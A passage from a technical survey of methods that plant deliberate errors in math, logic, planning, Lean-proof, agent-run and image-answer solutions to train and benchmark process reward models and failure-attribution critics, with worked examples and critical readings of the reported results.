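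In a small trial, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inserted errors about as reliably as Llama but would have cost over $400 per 12,000 instances, so the team chose Llama.

### One problem from start to finish

One demonstration uses this problem: Ann spends $75 on 5 pairs of shorts at $7 each, 2 pairs of shoes at $10 each, and 4 tops that all cost the same. How much does each top cost?

The correct solution has five steps:

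1. The shorts cost 5 × 7 = $35.
2. The shoes cost 2 × 10 = $20.
3. Together they cost 35 + 20 = $55.
4. That leaves 75 − 55 = $20 for the tops.
5. Ann bought 4 tops, so each cost 20 / 4 = $5.

Suppose the injector is given step 5. The step repeats the number of tops from the question, so it is suitable for a context inconsistency. The injector could also get the step's division wrong or miscopy the $20 from step 4. The step states no real-world fact, so the injector should output "no" for a factual inconsistency.

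For a context inconsistency, the injector receives the question and steps 1 to 4. The corrupted step in the demonstration says that Ann bought 5 tops for $20, so each cost 20 / 5 = $4. The division is correct, but in the question Ann bought 4 tops.

FG-PRM consists of six PRMs, one for each kind of error. The table shows the correct labels for two of them and for an ordinary PRM.

| Step | Context inconsistency? | Calculation error? | Ordinary PRM |
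|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | No | No | Correct |
| 5, corrupted | Yes | No | Wrong |

All of these labels can be read from the injector's record, as long as the model did what the prompt asked. Li and colleagues checked 50 instances of each kind of error by hand and judged the injection successful in between 88% (context inconsistency) and 100% (fabrication) of them. In one failure, the injector wrote a correct step instead of a logical inconsistency. In another, the prompt asked for a calculation error and the model subtracted 9 where it should have subtracted 3. The step was wrong but its arithmetic was right, so it was labeled with the wrong kind of error.

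The true success rate may be lower, because at least one of the published successes is doubtful. The problem asks for the distance between the centres of a triangle's inscribed and circumscribed circles, and the injector's step calculates the triangle's area. Li and colleagues count this as an instruction inconsistency because the question doesn't ask for the area. But the area is correct and their own reference solution needs it to find the answer, so a critic trained on this example would learn to reject a useful step.

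Despite such noise, FG-PRM chose correct solutions more often than the other critics in the team's comparison, including a PRM trained on human-labelled steps.

### What to do with the steps after the error

Ann's solution ends at the corrupted step, but errors often come earlier. If the injector had instead written 35 + 20 = $65 in step 3, developers could cut off the remaining steps, leave them unchanged, or have the model rewrite them to follow from the error.

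| Later steps | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off | 35 + 20 = 65 | | |
| Left as they were | 35 + 20 = 65 | 75 − 55 = 20 | 20 / 4 = 5 |
| Rewritten | 35 + 20 = 65 | 75 − 65 = 10 | 10 / 4 = 2.50 |

A PRM that reads from left to right scores step 3 before it processes step 4, so all three versions provide the same training signal for step 3. They differ in what the PRM learns about the later steps, whose labels are debatable. For instance, 75 − 55 = 20 is true of Ann's shopping but doesn't follow from the $65 above it. Like ProcessBench, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids labeling these later steps by recording only the position of the first wrong step. If developers train a left-to-right PRM only on the labels up to that position, the choice among the three versions makes no difference.

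The choice matters more for a critic that reads the whole solution before it answers, such as one that writes a critique.

Cutting off the steps after the error leaves no doubtful labels. FG-PRM prompts the injector for only the next step, so the injected text stops at the error. A critic trained on these solutions may learn to flag whichever step comes last, or any solution that stops before the final answer. This could affect one version of FG-PRM, which uses Longformer, because Longformer reads text in both directions and can detect where the solution ends. Developers could reduce the risk by cutting some correct solutions short as well.

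**Leaving the later steps unchanged** gives two solutions that differ in only one step. The final answer usually stays correct, so a critic can't find the error by checking the answer, and it learns that a right answer can follow a wrong step. But, as in the earlier coupon example, the critic may learn to spot the mismatch (here between $65 and $55) instead of checking the sum.

Rewriting the steps after the corrupted one keeps them from contradicting it, so the critic has to check each step against the question and the steps before it. But rewriting gives the injector more chances to make a second, unrecorded mistake or to return to the right answer by accident. If a program can represent the problem, a solver can recompute the later steps instead.

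*Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) prompts a model to rewrite a solution with one subtle error, reason logically from the error without mentioning it, and stop before the final answer. The paper uses the resulting text to train a solver to recover from flawed reasoning, but the same text could train a critic.

Sometimes the later steps need no rewriting after an error is injected. In one of FG-PRM's examples, the injector miscopies the function $4x^7 + x^5 + 3x^2 - 2x + c$ as $4x^5 + x^3 + 3x^2 - 2x + c$. The problem uses the function only at $x = -1$, where both versions have the same value, so the original later steps remain correct. A critic can find this error only by comparing the step with the question.

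### StructReward's single-step rewrites

In *StructReward*, Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) train models that reason about images. They plant errors in solutions by the model they are training and leave the later steps unchanged.

During training, the model solves problems with known answers. The team takes solutions with the right final answer and asks a stronger language model to rewrite exactly one step. A program then checks that one step has changed materially, that the others have kept their content, numbering and order, and that the solution still has a readable format. Each pair of original and altered solutions provides three kinds of exercise:

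- detecting whether a solution contains an error;
- locating the altered step;
- choosing the correct version when the two appear in random order.

The model trains on these exercises alongside its ordinary problems, so it learns to critique solutions as well as write them. Li, Sun and Zhao plant errors rather than use the model's own wrong solutions, which may contain several interacting errors and make it unclear what the model should point to. A planted error has a single known location, and the surrounding text is still the model's own writing. The solutions come from the current version of the model, so the examples keep up with it as it improves.

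The checks can't establish that the altered step is wrong, because the stronger model might replace a valid step with a different valid one. The original solution might also already contain an error, since the team selects it only for its final answer. In either case, a model trained on the exercises would learn something false.

With all its components, StructReward raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks from 60.3% to 64.4%. Without the rewritten steps, the average was 63.0%. The 1.4-point difference comes from one training run of each version, so it could be partly chance. The scores measure how well the model solves problems, and the team didn't separately report how well it finds errors.

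*Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024) also starts from a model's own correct solutions. The same model replaces, swaps or deletes a few tokens in each step to produce errors such as a wrong number or a missing term. The model is then trained to prefer the original solution. This method has no critic, but its pairs of original and edited solutions are much like StructReward's.

### Test sets made by prompting

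Researchers have used prompted corruption to test critics as well as to train them. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to alter correct solutions from PRM800K. The benchmark has 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels, in nine categories. Eight contain planted faults, including contradictions between steps, missing conditions, and rules applied where they aren't valid. The ninth contains several correct solutions to the same problem, to test whether a critic accepts them all.

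GPT-4o could change the question, alter steps or add new ones. It returned the new solution, a list of the steps it had modified, a list of the steps that were wrong, and a reason for the changes. Separate lists are useful because an injector may have to reword a step that remains correct. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items for Song and colleagues and judged over 92% of the changes to be plausible errors of the right kind.

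However, the wording of some altered steps reveals the error. In one example, the correct solution substitutes $x^2 = x + 1$, and the altered step begins "Incorrectly substitute $x^2 = x - 1$". A critic could reject this step because of its first word, without checking the algebra. Models that insert bugs into code also tend to add comments about them.

Another example shows how hard it is to label a long error. The solution correctly reduces a product of four terms to $\sin^2\frac{\pi}{8}\,\sin^2\frac{3\pi}{8}$. GPT-4o then adds a detour that uses the formula for the sum of two sines, and the benchmark marks steps 8 to 15 as wrong. But the formula in step 9 is true, and the next two steps apply it correctly. The first false equation is in step 12, which gives the sine of π/4 as 1. The benchmark also marks step 14 as wrong, although that step's claim that the detour doesn't help is correct.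 The solution still reaches the right answer of 1/8. A critic would lose marks for accepting the true statement in step 9, as one of Google's Gemini models did.

Song and colleagues score critics on PRMBench by averaging their F1 on correct steps and their F1 on wrong steps. People scored 83.8 on a sample of the benchmark, while the best of the 25 models scored 68.8 and the best process reward model (PRM) scored 68.2. Part of this gap arises because PRMBench counts redundant steps as faults even though they are true. The best PRM flagged only 5.4% of them, which is reasonable for a critic trained to judge correctness.

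PRMBench scores also had little connection with how well the PRMs chose among eight solutions to a problem. The PRM from *Math-Shepherd* had the lowest score of the 13 compared, at 47.0, but the third-best accuracy at choosing solutions. However, all 13 accuracies were within two percentage points of each other, so the test barely distinguished the PRMs.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic-PRMBench*, used GPT-4o in much the same way to make 2,995 flawed solutions. They group the errors by what the solver was doing, such as restating the problem, breaking it into parts or combining results, and divide these groups into 20 narrower types.

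PRMBench labels a smaller share of the steps after the first error as wrong than Socratic-PRMBench does. In PRMBench, the average solution has 5.6 steps after the first wrong one, and only about one of them is labeled wrong. In Socratic-PRMBench, two of the four later steps are. PRMBench's redundant steps explain some of the difference, since they leave the rest of the solution correct. A critic trained to flag only the first error would miss many of the steps that Socratic-PRMBench labels wrong.

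Errors affect the most steps when they come early. In Socratic-PRMBench, mistakes in restating the problem first appear at step 1.5 on average and affect 4.2 steps, while mistakes in combining results first appear at step 7.2 and affect two. Process reward models (PRMs) tended to flag errors late. In one example, step 2 of a solution to a differential equation leaves out the substitution needed to find a constant. The PRM marked that step as correct but flagged a faulty conclusion in step 5.

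## Errors planted in formal reasoning and recomputed

In formal logic, a program can confirm that a corrupted step is wrong, which it usually can't do when a language model corrupts an ordinary written solution. A step follows from its prefix (the given facts and rules, plus the earlier steps) if the prefix can't be true while the step's conclusion is false. To test this, a solver adds the negation of the conclusion to the prefix and searches for a way to make everything true at once. If there is none, the step follows.

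Whether a step counts as an error can depend on which statements it may use. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the premises "A implies B", "B implies C" and A. A solution correctly derives B, then derives C from B and "A implies B". C follows from the premises as a whole but not from the two statements the step cites, so the step is wrong only if the developer tests it against the cited statements alone.

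### Breaking a verified chain

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, plant errors in chains of logical steps and recompute everything after the error. Suppose we know that Mara works nights, and have three rules:

- If Mara works nights, she sleeps in the daytime.
- Mara either sleeps in the daytime or attends the morning class, but not both.
- Mara either attends the morning class or watches the recording, but not both.

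The method has six stages:

1. Build a correct chain backwards from a target, here "Mara watches the recording". The third rule gives this if she doesn't attend the class, so that becomes the next goal. The process repeats until it reaches a given fact, and a symbolic prover checks every step.
2. Choose a step $k$ for the error, here step 2.
3. Apply an error that fits the rule used at that step. Step 2 uses an "exclusive or", so the injector can treat it as an ordinary "or", which allows both sides to be true. It concludes that Mara attends the class.
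4. Recompute the later steps from the corrupted state. If Mara attends the class, the third rule implies that she doesn't watch the recording.
5. Test whether the planted conclusion follows from the original prefix, and reject the sample if it does. Here the prefix is consistent with Mara missing the class, so the sample passes.
6. Translate both chains into English. A language model writes a short background story and two sentences for each symbol, one for true and one for false. Both chains use the same sentences, and the model avoids words such as "mistake" that would give the label away.

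| Step | Correct chain | Corrupted chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mara sleeps in the daytime | Mara sleeps in the daytime |
| 2 | She doesn't attend the morning class | She attends the morning class |
| 3 | She watches the recording | She doesn't watch the recording |

The finished sample is a tuple $(G, C^+, C^-, k, e)$ of the goal, the correct chain, the corrupted chain, the position of the first error and the type of error.

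Mara's sample was bound to pass stage 5, because the planted conclusion contradicts one that follows from consistent premises. The test matters more when an error adds a claim instead of contradicting a valid one. Suppose a rule says that Mara speaks French or German, and the injector treats "or" as "and" to conclude that she speaks German. If another rule already implies that she speaks German, the conclusion is correct and the sample must be discarded.

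### Errors that the solver can't reject

Chi and Wang use eleven kinds of error. Seven are local, such as ignoring a condition or confusing "and" with "or". The other four are structural: using a rule backwards, repeating a step, skipping a needed step, and arguing in a circle. A structural error can still lead to a derivable conclusion, so for these Chi and Wang check the direction of the rule, the order of the steps or the presence of a cycle, rather than derivability.

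In one of Chi and Wang's samples, the correct chain establishes that a baker makes animal-shaped pastries, then uses this to conclude that he enjoys baking. The corrupted chain omits the step about pastries and directly concludes that he enjoys baking. But the given facts and rules imply the omitted fact, so the conclusion still follows from the prefix, and every later conclusion matches the correct chain. Chi and Wang define a step as valid if its conclusion is derivable from the prefix, so by their definition this chain contains no error.

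They nevertheless label the planted step and every step after it as wrong. In the baker example, this teaches a critic to reject several true conclusions that follow from the steps before them. Structural errors make up about a fifth of the 20,000 training examples. A program can apply the labels without mistakes, but they don't always match what a reader would call an error.

### Gains in logic and weak transfer to mathematics

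Chi and Wang trained two small models as critics on these examples. For each problem in seven logic benchmarks, the untrained version of the same model wrote eight solutions. The critic scored each step and picked the solution whose lowest step score was highest. The table shows average accuracy.

| Critic | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Two critics trained on other data | 0.557 and 0.575 | 0.601 and 0.610 |
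| Trained on planted errors | 0.591 | 0.615 |

The other two Qwen critics are released mathematics PRMs, and the one that scored 0.601 was trained on PRM800K. Chi and Wang's critic beat the better of the two by only half a percentage point, even though the tests were much closer to its own training data.

For Qwen, the trained critic also clearly beat taking the most common answer, which scored 0.540. For Llama, the gain over voting is uncertain. The paper reports 0.574 for voting, but the scores it lists for the seven benchmarks average 0.609, which would put voting ahead of the trained critic. At least one of the listed scores must be wrong, because on one benchmark the voting score is higher than the share of problems for which any of the eight answers was correct.

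Training on planted logic errors raised the Llama critic's F1 on ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark, from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. That is still poor compared with Llama critics trained on rollout labels, which score 26.6 and 28.4, and one trained on PRM800K, which scores 46.9. The untrained score of 4.1 probably understates what the model could already do, since Kamoi and colleagues found that an untrained Llama 3.1 8B ranks correct steps above wrong ones more often than chance. F1 also depends on the critic's threshold for calling a step wrong, so some of the gain may come from learning a better threshold.

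### Recalculated formulas

The same idea works for calculations if a solver can execute each step. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026) write each step as an operation, its inputs and its result, with units. GPT-5.2 proposes a wrong formula or a wrong variable with the same unit, and a solver recalculates the result. Suppose a 2 kg cart speeds up from 4 to 10 metres per second, and the task is to find its final kinetic energy. Using the starting speed gives ½ × 2 × 4² = 16 joules instead of 100. The arithmetic and units are right, so a critic has to detect that the step uses the wrong speed.

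Here the solver guarantees that the planted step is a valid calculation, but not that it is wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on GPT-5.2, which also judged which original steps were correct. After training on 140,000 planted errors and as many correct steps, the critic scored 68.8 on ProcessBench, or 74.2 when combined with a program that checks the calculations. A critic of the same size trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. GPT-5.2's judgement may explain much of that difference, so it isn't clear how much the planted errors contributed.

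### Wrong moves in planning problems

Solving a planning problem means finding actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard way to write such problems. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) treats a plan as a piece of reasoning and each action as a step.

In each state, a program draws several random actions, including impossible ones, and uses a planner to grade them. Some are wrong by chance, so the program doesn't need to alter correct steps to create errors. It then takes the best action and repeats the process from the new state until it reaches the goal. The steps before each graded action are therefore correct, and no later steps need recomputing.

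Most of the examples below concern a ferry that has to take a car from dock A to dock B.

| Reward | Kind of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | Unload the car before it is on board |
| 0.25 | Makes the goal unreachable | In a puzzle where doors break after use, leave a lit room by its only door before turning off the light |
| 0.5 | Forces a return to an earlier state | Sail to B without the car |
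| 0.75 | Works, but isn't part of an optimal plan | With the car on board, sail to dock C first |
| 1 | Belongs to an optimal plan | Load the car |

These rewards measure progress as well as validity. Sailing to B without the car breaks no rule, but it wastes time.

The program produced 984,974 graded steps from 14,714 problems in eleven domains, and templates turned them into English. Pisano and Navigli then trained critics on existing data with and without an equal amount of planning data. They also took a strong PRM trained on a private dataset and trained it further on planning data. The table shows F1 before and after adding the planning data. On MR-Ben, critics must find the first error in subjects that include mathematics, physics, medicine and logic.

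| Model | Existing data | ProcessBench | MR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PRM800K | 60.6 → 62.9 | 30.9 → 36.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM800K | 46.9 → 49.3 | 28.1 → 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-Shepherd | 30.4 → 44.0 | 8.2 → 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Private dataset | 73.5 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 35.9 |

The paper's 13.4% average improvement on ProcessBench is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from the Math-Shepherd critic, which had approved almost everything. On Omni-MATH, the hardest subset, planning data raised the share of errors that this critic located from 4.0% to 13.6%, but cut the share of correct solutions it passed from 96.7% to 79.7%. Both PRM800K critics got slightly worse on Omni-MATH and improved mainly on grade-school problems.

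The gains outside mathematics are larger and more consistent. But the mixed training sets were twice the size of the originals, and Pisano and Navigli didn't test the effect of adding the same amount of other data. Planning data alone also doesn't seem to be enough. A Qwen critic trained only on it scored 18.4 on ProcessBench, about as low as Chi and Wang's.

### Broken proofs in Lean

Lean is a formal language for mathematics with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step is justified. *FormalRewardBench*, by Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), tests whether critics can tell valid Lean proofs from invalid ones without running the checker. It has 250 pairs of proofs, 50 from each of five error strategies, all of which use Claude Opus 4.5:

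- **Minimal change.** The model alters one small part of a correct proof. To prove $a < c$ from $h_1: a < b$ and $h_2: b < c$, a correct proof applies `lt_trans h1 h2`, and the flawed one applies `lt_trans h2 h1`.
- **Forced mistake.** The model writes a new proof with a typical error, such as citing the lemma $0 + n = n$ to prove $n + 0 = n$.
- **Verbose proof.** The model writes a long proof with many intermediate results. The prompt doesn't ask for an error, so these errors are the model's own.
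- **Misleading comments.** The model adds comments defending a failed proof by a specialised theorem prover.
- **Python code.** The model writes a Python program that solves the problem, where the task requires a Lean proof.

For every strategy except the Python one, Ulusan and colleagues keep a flawed proof only if Lean can parse it, the checker rejects it, and the rejection isn't due to a trivial slip. Only the minimal changes are error injection in the strict sense, because the other strategies don't start from a correct proof.

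A critic gets credit for a pair only if it prefers the valid proof in both presentation orders, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, which had written most of the flawed proofs, did best with 59.8%. The best specialised theorem prover reached 24.4%, so skill at writing proofs didn't carry over to judging them. The strategies also differed greatly in difficulty. One model trained to judge answers rejected the Python code every time but passed only 2% of the tests with verbose proofs.

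Planted errors in Lean proofs can also serve as training data. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, made 260,125 broken proofs from 39,492 correct ones. In about 60% of them, a program replaced a theorem with a similar one. In the rest, either a program swapped proof commands or a language model rewrote one line or the end of the proof. Lean's error message may point to a line far from the change, so the injector's record of the change still helps locate the error. The team trained repair models rather than critics. Given the error message, a 4-billion-parameter model repaired 27.4% of the test proofs in one attempt, up from 1.1% before training.

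Wang and colleagues first asked a language model for an "interesting" error, but it kept making the same few superficial changes. When they asked for specific well-known pitfalls, many of the altered proofs still passed the checker.

### Labelling errors that nobody planted

A solver can also label errors that models make on their own. In FoVer, Kamoi and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write formal solutions to logic problems and grade-school word problems. They checked the logic with the solver Z3 and the word problems with Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. This gave them 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong.

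Isabelle normally stops at the first error. To label every step, the team checked each one separately, replacing the justifications of the others with `sorry`, Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof. Each check therefore assumes the other steps are right. In Mara's corrupted chain, this method would label only step 2 as wrong, because step 3 follows from it. Chi and Wang label both steps as wrong.

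FoVer's training carried over to ordinary written mathematics. Kamoi and colleagues measured this on ProcessBench with AUROC, the probability that a critic scores a random correct step above a random wrong one. AUROC rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, the increase shows that the critics got better at telling correct steps from wrong ones. The gain was smaller when the critics chose among seven solutions to a math problem, with average accuracy rising from 53.0% to 54.7% for Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% for Qwen.

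Formal labels may also make a critic too strict. In one solution, a step harmlessly rounded 5.444... to 5.44. The untrained Llama scored the step 1.00, but the trained version scored it 0.68.

Kamoi and colleagues object that planting errors produces "artificial and unnatural errors". The concern is reasonable, and Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the range of errors that models make. But FoVer can use only the errors its models happen to make, in the proportions they occur. Planting lets developers choose the place and kind of each error and pair it with a correct version of the same chain. Chi and Wang used this control to make rare kinds of error more common in their training set. Neither team trained the same critic on both planted and natural errors, so their results don't show whether the added control outweighs the loss of naturalness.

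## Planted errors in agent runs, image answers and prose

A solver can confirm that a logical step is wrong, but it can't check whether a web search used the wrong year, an answer misdescribes a photograph, or a summary misreports an article. Developers who plant such errors need other evidence that the change made the work worse. With agents, they can rerun the task and see whether it now fails. With image answers and prose, they mostly assume that the change made a true statement false.

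### Replaying a run with one step altered

Many agent systems combine several language-model agents that take turns, such as a planner, a web searcher and a programmer. When a task fails, someone has to work out which agent went wrong and at which step, a problem called failure attribution. Labelled examples are scarce because experts have to read long logs to produce them. The standard test set, Who&When, has only 184 failed runs.

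Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a larger training set automatically in *AgenTracer*. They looked for the "decisive error" in a failed run, the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. Let $\Omega(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let $R(\tau, t, a)$ be the run after action $a$ replaces step $t$ and the agents redo everything that follows. The decisive error is the smallest $t$ for which a corrected action $a'_t$ gives $\Omega(R(\tau, t, a'_t)) = 1$.

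To plant an error, the method starts from a successful run and has the language model DeepSeek-R1 write a harmful version $\tilde{a}_t$ of one step $t$, for example code that returns the wrong value. The agents then continue from that step. If the task now fails, so that $\Omega(R(\tau, t, \tilde{a}_t)) = 0$, the method keeps the new run and records $t$ and the agent that acted at that step. If the agents still succeed, it tries another step.

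Zhang and colleagues also labelled runs that had failed naturally. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the right answer and had it suggest a small correction to each step in turn until a corrected run succeeded. Together, the two procedures produced 2,476 labelled runs from six agent systems, covering coding, mathematics and general tasks such as web research.

The team used reinforcement learning on most of these runs to train AgenTracer-8B, a critic based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Half of the reward depends on naming the right agent and half on naming the right step. A guess one step away gets 61% of the step reward, and a guess two steps away gets 14%.

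The table shows how often each model named the exact step on Who&When without seeing the correct answer to the task. The short runs have at most ten steps, and the long ones average about 52.

| Model | 126 short runs | 58 long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 37.3% | 20.7% |

Training raised the number of errors AgenTracer-8B located correctly from 9 to 59 out of 184, which is strong evidence that the critic learned something useful about natural failures. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, located 60. AgenTracer-8B leads only when both models are given the correct answer, by 66 to 61, so the comparison is closer than the paper's emphasis on outperforming Claude suggests. The team didn't train a critic on planted errors alone, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the planted errors.

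### Is the altered step the decisive error?

Zhang and colleagues state that if the altered run fails, the altered step is "by definition" the decisive error. This is a reasonable working label, but it doesn't follow from their definition.

Agents usually choose their words partly at random, so a replay can fail for a reason unrelated to the altered step. If a system fails one replay in five even when nobody has changed anything, a harmless change will pass the filter about one time in five, and the critic will learn to mark a correct step as an error. If agents always behaved identically in identical circumstances, restoring the original step would bring back the original success, and the failure could be attributed to the altered step with certainty.

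The definition can also label a correct step before the planted error as the decisive error. Suppose a run has an error planted in step 5. If one replaces step 1 with an equally good action and lets the agents redo the rest, the planted error disappears, because the agents never made it themselves. The task will probably succeed, so step 1 is the decisive error under the formula. Presumably the decisive step is also meant to be wrong in itself, but the formula doesn't require this.

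Recovery raises a more practical problem. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which region had the highest infant formula sales in the first quarter of 2024, and the web agent downloads a file with the wrong date. Suppose an injector plants the same error in a successful run that includes a checking agent:

| Step | Successful run | Altered run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner | Assigns the work | Assigns the work |
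| 2. Web agent | Downloads the 2024 file | Downloads the 2023 file |
| 3. Programmer | Adds up sales by region | Adds up sales by region, correctly but for 2023 |
| 4. Checker | Confirms the file's date | Approves the file without reading its date |
| 5. Planner | Answers "South" | Answers "North" |

If the checker had noticed the date and sent the web agent back, the task would have succeeded and the method would have discarded the run. Because the checker missed it, the method keeps the run and labels step 2, even though correcting step 4 would also have saved the task. Choosing the earliest such step is a sensible convention for finding where the trouble began, but it's less helpful to a developer whose checker catches nine wrong files out of ten and who wants to know why it missed this one. Discarding successful runs also selects for runs in which a later agent could have recovered but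 didn't, so many of the kept runs probably contain a second, unlabelled error.

*VERSE* (2026) describes an experiment with 3,868 single faults of fifteen kinds, planted in 297 successful runs, and another 780 cases with two faults at once. Two faults together made more runs fail than either did alone. The diagnosing model included the right class of fault among its candidates 98.7% of the time, but named the exact step in only 36.9% of cases and came within one step in 57.3%. Some of these misses are arguably a matter of labelling, because it isn't obvious which step an omission belongs to. When the fault removed something, such as an edit, the model usually named the message just after the gap.

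### Aegis and the injection plan

In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) label agents and kinds of error, so they don't have to identify the decisive step. Before each altered run, they write an injection plan listing one or more agents and the kinds of error each should make. A language model called the manipulator then carries out the plan by either changing what the chosen agent reads before it acts or replacing what the agent produces. It adapts the error to the task, so in a mathematics problem it might write a plausible but wrong calculation.

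Kong and colleagues planted fourteen kinds of error in runs from six agent systems. The kinds come from a scheme that other researchers developed by studying more than 150 real failures, and they include departing from an assigned role, withholding information from another agent and skipping a check. If an altered run fails, the plan for the planted error becomes its label. Kong and colleagues collected 9,533 such runs.

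To limit the role of chance, they had the agents always choose the most likely output in both the original and altered runs. This makes it much more likely that the intervention caused the failure, but it doesn't show that every part of the plan did. If a plan makes two agents err and the first error alone would have caused the task to fail, the label still attributes the failure to both. The manipulator may also not have followed the plan, just as FG-PRM's injector sometimes didn't follow its prompts.

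Kong and colleagues scored critics with six F1 measures, covering agents, kinds of error and agent-error pairs. The table shows the average of the six scores on planted failures and on Who&When.

| Critic | Planted failures | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, before and after supervised training | 13.7 → 34.4 | 14.3 → 18.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, before and after reinforcement learning | 13.6 → 14.6 | 12.6 → 20.5 |
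| OpenAI's o3, untrained for the task | 18.8 | 21.8 |

The 14-billion-parameter critic had the highest overall score in the paper, 26.5 against o3's 20.2, but its lead came entirely from planted failures, and o3 did better on natural ones. The smaller reasoning model hardly improved on planted failures but gained the most on natural ones. Some of that gain may be due to format, since the model's answers were often too long at first and were cut off.

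After two passes of supervised training on planted failures, the critics kept improving on planted failures but got worse on natural ones. Kong and colleagues conclude that the critics had begun to learn the style of the synthetic data, so they stopped training at two passes. Since they used Who&When to choose that stopping point, the scores on natural failures are probably slightly too high. The error-type labels in Who&When are also uncertain, because a language model assigned them from people's written explanations.

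### Training on successful runs alone

Several methods from 2026 don't use planted errors. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, OAT, on about 80 successful runs. A language model turns each step into a vector, and OAT learns how these vectors normally change over a run. In a failed run, OAT scores each step by the squared distance between the actual vector and the one it predicted, and steps with high scores are suspected of causing the failure.

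OAT reached an F1 of 0.435 on new failures from the same source as the training runs, compared with 0.212 for GPT-4o and 0.181 for GPT-5 when prompted to find the errors. On Who&When, its best version scored 0.225, compared with about 0.15 for both GPT models. This version always names three steps, and the labelled step was among them in 45% of runs. The reported speedup of 200 to 5,000 times excludes the time needed to compute the vectors, so it applies only if the developer saved them while the agents were running. Otherwise, OAT is 4 to 35 times faster.

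Yeh and colleagues object to the idea of a single decisive step, because several errors can build on one another and an annotator usually can't rerun a task to see whether one correction would have prevented the failure. They instead mark every step that was wrong in its context, went uncorrected and contributed to the failure. Their failed runs averaged 1.56 such steps, and one had twelve. They did not compare OAT with AgenTracer-8B.

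*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, by a different team (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compares its method directly with AgenTracer-8B. Its filter, DuoTrace, also learns only from successful runs. It passes the most unusual 20% of steps, and the steps directly connected to them, to a language model that makes the final judgement. The best combination of filter and judging method named the exact step at fault in 50.0% of Who&When runs, compared with 32.1% for AgenTracer-8B. However, the same judging method scored 41.9% without the filter, so more than half of the lead did not come from training on successful runs. Averaged over six judging methods, the filter added 7.7 points.

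Both teams acknowledge that an unusual step isn't necessarily harmful. Later steps can also look stranger than the error that caused them. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and then spends many steps trying to get back. A critic that scores each step separately may mark one of the recovery attempts as the error. Their method, SOAP, learns from failed runs without step labels and shifts some of the suspicion from each step to the earlier steps it depends on.

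They also retested OAT alongside the critic from *StepFinder* (2026), which learned from 4,168 failed runs written by a language model, each with a known root cause. The model was prompted to rewrite an existing failure with a different cause. Unlike AgenTracer's altered runs, these were made without replaying the task.

| Critic | Training runs | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAT | Successful | 16.7% | 10.1% |
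| StepFinder | Synthetic failures, labelled | 15.9% | 13.3% |
| SOAP | Natural failures, unlabelled | 47.6% | 34.5% |

These figures are the share of runs in which each method named the exact step, with one guess per run, on half of Who&When. OAT and StepFinder did about equally badly, so the retest gives no reason to prefer successful runs to synthetic failures. SOAP did far better, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tuned it on a separate fifth of Who&When, using step labels, and the test had only 29 long runs.

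### False details in answers about images

In *Critic-V*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) planted errors in answers about images. They gave GPT-4o a question, an image and a correct answer, and prompted it to insert one to five false details. Three other models that can read images then wrote critiques of the altered answer.

The planted details make it possible to rank these critiques without human help. If $G$ is the set of planted errors and $C$ the set of errors that a critique names, its main score is the Jaccard index

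$$J(G, C) = \frac{|G \cap C|}{|G \cup C|},$$

the number of errors in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose GPT-4o planted three errors. A critique that names two of them and nothing else scores 2/3, or 0.67. One that names all three along with five imaginary errors scores 3/8, or 0.38. This keeps a critique from scoring well just by complaining about everything. It also penalises a critique for pointing out a real error that was already in the answer. The final score adds a weighted rating from GPT-4o.

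Zhang and colleagues produced 29,012 question-and-answer examples with ranked critiques and trained a critic, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2-VL-7B, to prefer the better critiques. They then had three models answer questions, read the critic's comments and answer again. Accuracy improved in 23 of 24 comparisons. On MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with images, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 73.2%. The exception was its score on MMStar, a general test, which fell from 60.7% to 56.2%.

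A control experiment supports training the critic. When an untrained copy of Qwen2-VL-7B served as its own critic, the model scored only 63.4% on MathVista. On MMBench, however, the score was barely higher with the trained critic than with the untrained one (82.8% against 82.1%).

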